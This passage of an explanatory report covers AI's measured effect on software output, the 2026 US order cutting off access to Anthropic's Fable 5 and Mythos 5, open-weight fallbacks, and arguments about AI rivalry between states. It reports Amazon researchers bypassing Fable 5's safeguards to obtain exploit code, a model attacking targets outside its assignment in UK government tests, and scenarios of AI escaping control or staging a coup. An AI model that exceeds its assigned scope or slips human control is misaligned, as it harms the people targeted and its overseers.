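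High adoption therefore doesn't establish peak, volume or weight. Nearly everyone in a country could use AI for recipes and email drafts while its specialists solved their hardest problems without it. Establishing volume would require measuring AI's share of expert-level work, which user counts don't do. Conversation counts also don't show whether anyone acted on the answers.

These data also don't count strongly against the three claims. Six weeks of work on the Riemann hypothesis would hardly change the percentages, because a conversation about a proof counts the same as one about sleep. Weighting conversations by tokens would help a little, since more valuable work tends to use more tokens, but the relationship is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

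### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for a change in output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer saves. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to the main program, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. A release is a version that developers publish for users.

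*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues, which compares each developer before and after adopting AI and removes changes that affected the whole company, is a 46% gain. Two other methods give gains of 14–18%, and one of these estimates wasn't statistically significant, though both methods may attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time. Most companies would probably gain less than this one, because it let developers spend as much on AI as they liked. Its monthly bill for Claude Code rose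 from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features also increased faster than routine maintenance. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it filled the gap mostly with AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality probably didn't collapse, but slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, could take years to appear. He and colleagues also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers.

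In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

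| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume in their model of weak links. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers measured no effect on releases for the newest agents, which can't publish a release themselves, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than 30%.

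More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. A growing share of them found almost no users. The data don't show whether these apps are poor or people just haven't discovered them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where a useful program may have only 12 users.

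Output per employee at Anthropic also rose less outside programming. Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer rose about 5.1-fold, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Even the smaller gains may not be due to AI, because demand for Claude was growing very quickly and the company was hiring to keep up. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

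### Firms and national productivity

Most firms are far from this stage. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Most American firms are small, so this figure may understate the share of workers whose employer uses AI. But a firm can use AI without reorganising its work around it, so the figure may also overstate how much those workers' jobs have changed.

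National productivity figures show no clear effect from AI yet. American output per hour worked grew by roughly 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025. That was faster than the 1.5% or so a year in the decade before the pandemic, but not unusual compared with earlier decades. The improvement also began before most companies had AI agents. In the euro area, which includes heavy AI users such as Ireland and France, productivity grew by about 1% a year or less.

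A simple calculation gives a small effect on national output. Suppose software development makes up 2% of a country's output. If AI increased finished software by 30%, as it did releases, national output would rise by 0.6%. Over three years, that is 0.2% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. If finished software had risen as much as commits did, national output would be 3.6% higher, and economists would probably have noticed.

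Comparing countries is not much help in measuring AI's effect on output, because the countries that use AI heavily were mostly rich already and some of their figures are hard to interpret. For example, Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because foreign companies moved patents and other assets there.

### Delay, mismeasurement or bottlenecks

AI's benefits may need more time. He and colleagues compare AI to computers, which raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while companies were buying computers in large numbers, and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that the most valuable uses of AI at 58 client companies often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. These companies had all chosen to buy Claude, so other companies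 may find such changes harder.

If delay is the main explanation, firms that reorganised early should pull further ahead each year in products and sales, even if they keep the same AI tools. The software company's experience partly fits this. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about twice as many after nine months. But the models also improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

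The bottleneck explanation predicts a different result. A software company could give half its teams a better coding model and the other half more reviewers and testers. If a shortage of human attention is holding back releases, the teams with more reviewers and testers should release more software, while the others should mostly accumulate code waiting for review and testing. The company in the study made a similar change when it handed much of its reviewing to AI, but it did so everywhere at once, and the study didn't measure how much more software reached customers.

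New companies offer another way to distinguish delay from bottlenecks, because they have no old routines to change. If start-ups that have used AI from the beginning also get only a few extra products from their extra code, the need to reorganise can't be the main obstacle. Some evidence supports delay. Adopting AI raised developers' pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones. However, the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit AI better however the company is organised.

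AI may also produce benefits that national accounts miss, such as a free answer that saves somebody a visit to a lawyer. In that case, direct counts of results should improve while GDP doesn't, with hospitals treating more patients with the same staff, for example, or planning offices deciding cases sooner. The app data are some evidence against this explanation, because they cover free apps as well as paid ones, and use hasn't risen. But they don't measure whether people got more out of each app, and hidden gains could be much larger in companies' internal software.

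Part of the delay before top-level reasoning raises measured productivity comes from the time needed to test its results, rather than from how firms organise themselves. An excellent drug target that AI found this year might be worth more than every app released in 2026, but it would add almost nothing to measured productivity until the 2030s because of the clinical trials required.

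## Who can grant or cut off access

Anyone who uses Claude outside the United States relies on an American company for access, and can lose it if the company or the US government decides to cut it off. Three episodes in 2026 give evidence of who holds that power. Two involve Anthropic models with names so similar that press reports have often mixed them up.

| Model | Announced | Intended users | Effect of the US order of 12 June |
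|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Some early testers kept it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | A small group of trusted partners | Off for everyone |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public | Off for everyone |

### Mythos Preview, April to June

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers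 had a similar tool.

That was a company's decision about its own product, but the US government soon had a say in it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes a White House meeting with Amodei on 17 April, when the administration wanted wider access to the model. At the end of the month, an official said the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Officials reportedly feared that Anthropic had too little compute to serve more customers without slowing the government's use. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

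These reports mention no legal order, so Anthropic could perhaps have gone ahead, but it spent several weeks consulting its partners and the government. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). The objection seems to have delayed these newcomers by about a month but not kept them out.

Nobody lost access in this episode, but some allies waited longer than others. In mid-April, Anthropic was planning to give Mythos to British banks (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). In early May, euro-area finance ministers wanted it for their banks too, but Washington had so far refused (The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*). OpenAI took advantage of the delay to offer the European Commission its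 own model (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A country is better off with two suppliers to choose from than with one, though both were American in this case.

### Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July

In June Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards on Mythos 5. Fable 5 sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

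Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the department threatened criminal and civil penalties (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for Americans too. Older Claude models kept running, and the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to Mythos Preview, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

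The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit, and all of them could (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic wanted its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

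Americans got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), a group of more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the 18 days to two weeks, and other reports round them to three. Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about them when the controls ended.

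Britain's alliance with the United States did not get it an exemption. The British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute had earned it early access to help test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that did not protect it from the ban. The EU negotiated with the White House. Reports differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had already begun using Mythos or was still arranging to.

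The location of the chips made no difference either. The order was addressed to the owner and applied according to the user's nationality, so a data centre in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi gave its host country no say. In the earlier example of a Kenyan hospital using an American model that runs in Norway, the American government could have stopped the diagnosis, and neither Kenya nor Norway could have restored it.

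The interruption is weak evidence of how much access matters. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so customers had hardly had time to rebuild their work around it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. Losing every American model after several years of use would be a very different test.

### Is an answer an export?

The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is doubtful that the law permits the order. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", which means releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States.

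Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive its answers but never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of Fable on enough of its answers (distillation). But the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

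Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department for its evidence and criteria, and asked who would decide whether to restore access (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

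The doubtful legal basis made no practical difference, because Anthropic complied the same evening while objecting in public. A customer sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the department defined no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

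### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities

OpenAI restricted access to some of Astra's capabilities on its own authority. It grades models by the harm they could do, under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote itself. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. When the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers got the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

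Existing users lost nothing under this restriction. It had no fixed end, though OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. By late November, Anthropic was comparing its cyber model with "GPT-6 Cyber" on its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which suggests that OpenAI now treats these abilities as a separate product. The government had been more directly involved in the launch of GPT-5.6, which it asked OpenAI to limit to vetted partners (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

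So far, restrictions of this kind leave most top-level reasoning available to people without permission. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, are again one model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. People without permission mainly lack the model's abilities in cybersecurity and some of biology. The cybersecurity abilities matter a great deal to a power company that wants to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. Price is becoming less of an obstacle, since Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens in April and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

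### Chips as an input

Controls on chip exports work more slowly than controls on models. A company can switch off a rented model within hours, while chips that have already arrived keep running. But a shortage of chips limits a country's use of all models, including those it has built itself.

The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to many other countries and created an export-control category for the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". Middle powers no longer face those caps, although some, including the Gulf states, still need American licences. The repeal also removed the category that might have given the government a firmer legal basis for its order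 on Fable 5.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on chips for China since then. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which isn't its best chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it. In its August 2026 forecast, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Washington has also been closing loopholes that let Chinese firms obtain chips through subsidiaries abroad (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). China's supply of American chips therefore depends on both governments, and in 2026 each had reasons to keep it small.

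America controls only part of the supply chain. The Dutch government licenses exports of the ASML machines that make advanced chips, which lets a country of 18 million people block an input that every frontier developer needs. The Dutch have used this power largely at America's urging. Using it against America would be far riskier, since ASML's machines contain American parts.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

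A country that loses access to American models could run an open-weight one. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report that open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by four months. If the lag is similar on METR's tasks, where the length of task that models can complete has doubled about every four months, the best open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed one can. The loss in ability is real, but many users would barely notice it.

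The estimate dates from May, and later scores show a clear gap. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of general ability by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The best open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, according to its developer, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models if their developers train specifically for the tests. And comparisons with publicly available closed models understate the lag in cybersecurity, where the best closed models, such as Mythos 5.2, aren't available to the public.

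Chinese firms still publish their models. Xiaomi's closest open-weight rivals in that comparison, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese too. But publishing is a commercial choice that firms can reverse, and the Chinese government could also order them to stop. Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025 while publishing smaller ones. Copies that people had already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall behind. After a year without new releases, a four-month lag would become 16 months. At the recent rate of progress METR measured, the length of tasks models can complete would double four times in 16 months, so the newest closed model could complete tasks 16 times as long as the best downloaded model could.

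Running these models also takes chips. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, consists of about a trillion numbers. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, more than six H100s can hold in memory. One university could manage to run a model that size, but serving a country is much harder. At the middle rate estimated earlier, about 15 AI workers per H100 used for inference, a million AI workers would need some 67,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $2 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. A government that plans to fall back on open models therefore has to buy the chips in advance, and most of them come from the country whose models it fears losing access to.

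### What middle powers are trying

France has the EU's best-known developer, Mistral. After the Fable order, French leaders called on their government to speed up its support for the company. Mistral publishes many of its models and employs people who know how to build them, so France would still have models and developers if it lost access to foreign AI. But Mistral is small. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML. This is about $2 billion, or 0.2% of what companies worldwide now invest each year in AI chips and data centres. Mistral also depends on Nvidia chips for training. A French ministry that insists on using Mistral probably gets weaker answers every day in exchange for protection against a rare interruption. That may be worthwhile for military planning but not for cancer research.

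The United Arab Emirates has chosen to host foreign companies' AI systems. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American firms announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The country gets construction, expertise and computing power close to its users, who already adopt AI at the highest rate in the world. In exchange, it agreed to invest in American data centres, and it needs American approval for the chips. G42 had earlier removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington. Even so, an order like the one in June would have barred Emiratis from using a model running in their own capital. The government has some leverage because it could cut the data centre's power, but doing so even once would probably end the arrangement.

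European governments are also trying to pool their resources. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If every chip were only as powerful as an H100, the full programme would have about 2.5% of the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise that figure, but the rest of the world is buying newer chips too. Sharing makes the centres affordable for countries that could never fill one alone, but those countries have to agree on where to build each centre and who may use it in an emergency, when all of them would want it at once. The scheme also doesn't provide a frontier model to run on the chips.

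Combining these approaches might work better. For example, Mistral's models could run on pooled European chips, which would keep a reasonable level of service going during a cut-off like the one in June. The service wouldn't match the best American models, and European taxpayers would be paying for capacity that is mainly useful in another cut-off, which may never happen.

### Firms and government inside the United States

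Control over AI is also divided within the leading country. In February 2026 the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two months later, other agencies were seeking exceptions so they could use Anthropic's Mythos, because the government's punishment of the company had also cut off their own access.

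The government did much better at stopping a release. One letter cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within hours, even though an executive order signed ten days earlier had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Blocking access takes little technical ability, but judging when to block it takes much more, and for that the government relied heavily on companies. Researchers at Amazon raised the warning, and Anthropic supplied much of the public evidence about how serious it was. Anthropic has since made commitments meant to reduce this dependence. It will give officials earlier access to important models, assign staff to work with them and set aside compute for their tests.

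On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas a company that ignored an export order could face prosecution. An auditor could give the government information that it lacked in June, if companies let the auditor see enough. The accord changes little for foreign governments because it includes no promise to maintain foreign customers' access.

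### Owning a system without commanding it

A government could own the chips and the model and still not have a usable system. In 2026 developers paused the training of some of their most capable models, and OpenAI shelved the public release of one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within set limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

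These results come from tests designed to provoke failures, so they don't measure how often the released versions misbehave. But they do show a burden of owning AI that a count of chips leaves out. A defence ministry with its own frontier model would need people who could tell whether the model was following orders, and would need to be willing to switch it off when it wasn't, even in the middle of a crisis.

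## Arguments about competition between states

Many people expect the country with the best AI to dominate the others, which is partly why governments want to control AI. That prediction depends on several steps of reasoning, and most people who argue for or against it have a commercial or national interest in the answer.

### The case that a lead in models decides power

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. Its case has four main premises:

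1. Compute matters more than any other input to AI, and the United States and its allies have far more of it than China.
2. This advantage compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and use its models to help build the next ones.
3. A government can put a new AI ability, such as coordinating swarms of drones, into military use within weeks.
4. Better AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies.

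Anthropic concludes that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and use it to set the rules for AI. Amodei argued in September that a lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with a tenth to a fifth of the compute, which is one problem for this argument. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers smuggle in chips, rent American chips in foreign data centres and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the answers of American models. This is plausible but hard to test, since Anthropic could attribute almost any Chinese success to copying.

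A new American export rule offers a partial test of Anthropic's explanation. American exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, exempts companies with American headquarters and aims to stop Chinese firms from using such chips abroad. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, the explanation will look stronger.

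Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own advice. It asks the government to tighten chip controls, act against copying and promote American AI abroad. The first two would hurt its Chinese competitors, and the third would help it sell Claude. But its position loses it customers too. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company refuses to serve any firm with a majority owner based in China, wherever the firm operates.

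### What a seven-month lead is worth

Suppose the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the time horizon doubles every four months. Seven months is 1.75 doublings, and 2^1.75 is about 3.4. If the Chinese model can do tasks that take a person 12 hours, the American one can do tasks that take about 40.

That doesn't make the United States 3.4 times as powerful, because both models can do the shorter tasks. Suppose tasks of up to 12 hours make up 70% of a defence ministry's computer work, and tasks of 12 to 40 hours make up another 15%. If each model could do every task within its time horizon, the American model would do 85% of the work and the Chinese model 70%, an American advantage of about a fifth. In the simple economic formula used earlier, where reasoning makes up a fifth of costs, even 3.4 times as much reasoning would raise output by only 16%.

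The extra 15% could still be decisive if it includes breaking into an enemy's air defences. But the Chinese model would have that ability seven months later, so the United States would have to use those months to extend its lead or do something China couldn't reverse. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be a much larger advantage, equivalent to a time horizon 8 to 64 times as long.

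A country with more chips could have an advantage even if both countries had the same model. Suppose the United States has seven times as many chips as China, and each wants to search 70,000 important programs for security flaws. If the United States can search 10,000 a week, it would finish in seven weeks, while China would need 49. For most of a year, American attackers could know about flaws that Chinese defenders hadn't found. The advantage would be smaller on a single hard problem, where extra attempts bring diminishing returns.

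In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts America's compute at nine times China's and treats this as a bigger advantage than a few months of research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* converts a tenfold advantage in compute into a lead of one to two years. That is about right if developers quadruple their training compute every year, since a tenfold increase would then take 20 months. But America's actual lead is shorter, so factors other than compute must also matter.

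### The case for deployment and manufacturing

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will give it an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on putting cheap, adequate models into factories, government offices and foreign markets as quickly as possible.

The argument for China's bet is that a model 90% as capable as the best one, and far cheaper, is good enough for most work, and that a country gains power from what its factories, offices and armed forces do with AI. China has plenty of electricity, leads in robotics and dominates in components such as transformers and batteries, so it could become stronger than the United States even with slightly worse models. Anthropic concedes that this could happen if China adopts AI faster.

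The military evidence so far gives this view some support. JPMorganChase finds that AI hasn't decisively changed the balance between major powers, although it is gradually improving intelligence gathering, logistics and decision-making. Ding's history of earlier technologies would lead us to expect this slow spread.

Dan Wang no longer expects China to win, mainly because its gap in compute with the United States keeps widening. That gap also weakens the case for deployment, since running models takes chips. In his Freedom Frequency essay, Wang points out that Beijing pushes its companies towards domestic chips, and that entrepreneurs remain afraid of the state after its crackdown on the Alibaba founder Jack Ma. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle because the country has the buildings and power but too few advanced servers.

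Supporters of the deployment argument can reply that small models need fewer chips, and that a drone or factory robot can run one on board. The chip shortage would then hurt China most in research, where large models run for a long time on each problem, and least in manufacturing. China could therefore fall behind in drug discovery while pulling ahead in robotics.

JPMorganChase sells finance and advice to companies that invest in AI, and in its report it tells them to pay more attention to geopolitics. Dan Wang writes for the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, and urges Americans to become more hopeful about AI. But his change of mind is more credible because it goes against the idea that made him well known, that China is an "engineering state" that builds while America litigates.

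### Countries without frontier AI

Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, is more worried about the 193 countries that have no frontier developer. He assumes that AI will keep improving quickly, that American developers will collect most of the profits, and that power will go to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. He adds that countries without a frontier developer can't tax or regulate one, and that America has reasons to serve its own customers first. Such countries would then face disruption from AI without a secure share of its benefits, and could permanently lose their influence.

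Leicht acknowledges that countries that lose influence can still prosper, and he expects them to keep getting richer and healthier, only more slowly than the leaders. Portugal, for example, produces about 0.3% of the world's output and has little influence over Washington or Beijing, yet its people live longer than Americans do. Leicht could reply that Portugal is safe because it has powerful allies. He compares the countries that fall behind to one that kept improving its sailing ships during the Industrial Revolution and was content until it met a steel-hulled steamship in battle.

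Leicht warns middle powers against protecting a national AI champion. He argues that a German machine maker that had to use a worse domestic model would become less competitive and then need protection itself. He recommends that middle powers offer sites, money and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. He thinks Washington would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose the computing power too.

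The Fable order in June weakens this argument. It barred foreigners from using two models wherever the chips were, but the chips could still run other models. It seems safer to follow Leicht's other suggestion and control something that AI developers or their customers can't do without, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips or India's drug factories. His advice would suit American developers, who need sites and power, but that doesn't make it bad for Portugal.

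### Rivalry and shared gains

Leicht's argument is strongest in contests where only relative ability counts. An investment fund still using last year's best model earns less than it did last year if its rivals now have a better one. In other fields, one country's progress helps everyone who hears about it.

| Field | If both sides' AI improves equally | If one side is months ahead |
|---|---|---|
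| Financial trading | Neither side gains much on the other | It makes money at the other's expense |
| Cyberattack | Depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more | It can use flaws until the other side repairs them |
| Medicine | Patients on both sides benefit | Its companies get the patents, but patients elsewhere can benefit later |
| Mathematics | Both sides can use the published results | It gets most of the credit |

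Whether a lead hurts or helps other countries can depend on how the leader uses it as well as on the field. A lead in cybersecurity hurts them if the leader keeps the flaws it finds secret, and can help them if it publishes the repairs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox web browser fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anyone who updates Firefox gets those repairs, including people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

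A company can charge more for a new drug than a poor country can pay, or a government can hold back supplies in an emergency. But a cancer drug works just as well in Portugal even if the United States had it first. A government that treats all AI progress as a race may give up such shared gains to keep a rival from benefiting.

### Lobbying and missing steps

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have promoted the idea of a race because it serves their interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while pushing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published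 an essay about the race and then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now worth over $1.5 billion.

This shows who profits from the story, but they could profit from it even if it were true. The story also doesn't lead to any one policy, since the Biden administration used it to justify restrictions and the Trump administration to justify reversing policies. Transformer's more important claim is that the companies misrepresent China's priorities. JPMorganChase's account of a government focused on deployment partly supports this, although Chinese companies are also trying to build frontier models.

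Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which focuses on catastrophic risks. The foundation has funded several sides of this argument, including RAND, an American research organisation that helped shape the policies Transformer criticises, and OpenAI, to which it once gave $30 million.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, accepts that America needs AI to deter attacks but calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain". Even with a better model, somebody still has to find the minerals for drones, build the factories, train the troops and get the drones to the battlefield. A supporter of the decisive-lead argument can fill in the missing steps for cyberattacks, which need no minerals or factories, but would have much more trouble doing so for drones.

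Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey China. Amodei does mention the danger that Chinese developers would lose control of their AI. His two warnings are consistent if he means that some systems might obey and others might not. But a country whose AI doesn't obey it hasn't gained the power described in the argument.

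### RAND's possible futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 report from RAND, describes eight possible futures. They include a coalition of democracies that leads the development of AGI, a new cold war between the United States and China, and a coup by AI systems. RAND treats the centralisation of AGI development as especially important. If only a few projects can build AGI, one country could gain a large advantage over the rest. Power spreads more widely if many projects can build it, and some of that power may go to groups that no government controls.

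A government can use scenarios without probabilities to see which policies depend on one particular future, but not to judge which future to expect. Export controls might preserve an American advantage in a cold war between two large projects, but they would do much less if many small groups could build AGI with chips they already had. Better cyber defences would help in both cases. RAND works largely for the American government, so its scenarios concentrate on what happens to the United States.

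### Deterrence by sabotage

A large lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that this danger could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their first premise is that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. Their second is that rivals could stop such a state, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They conclude that no state would try to dominate through AI, because it would expect sabotage.

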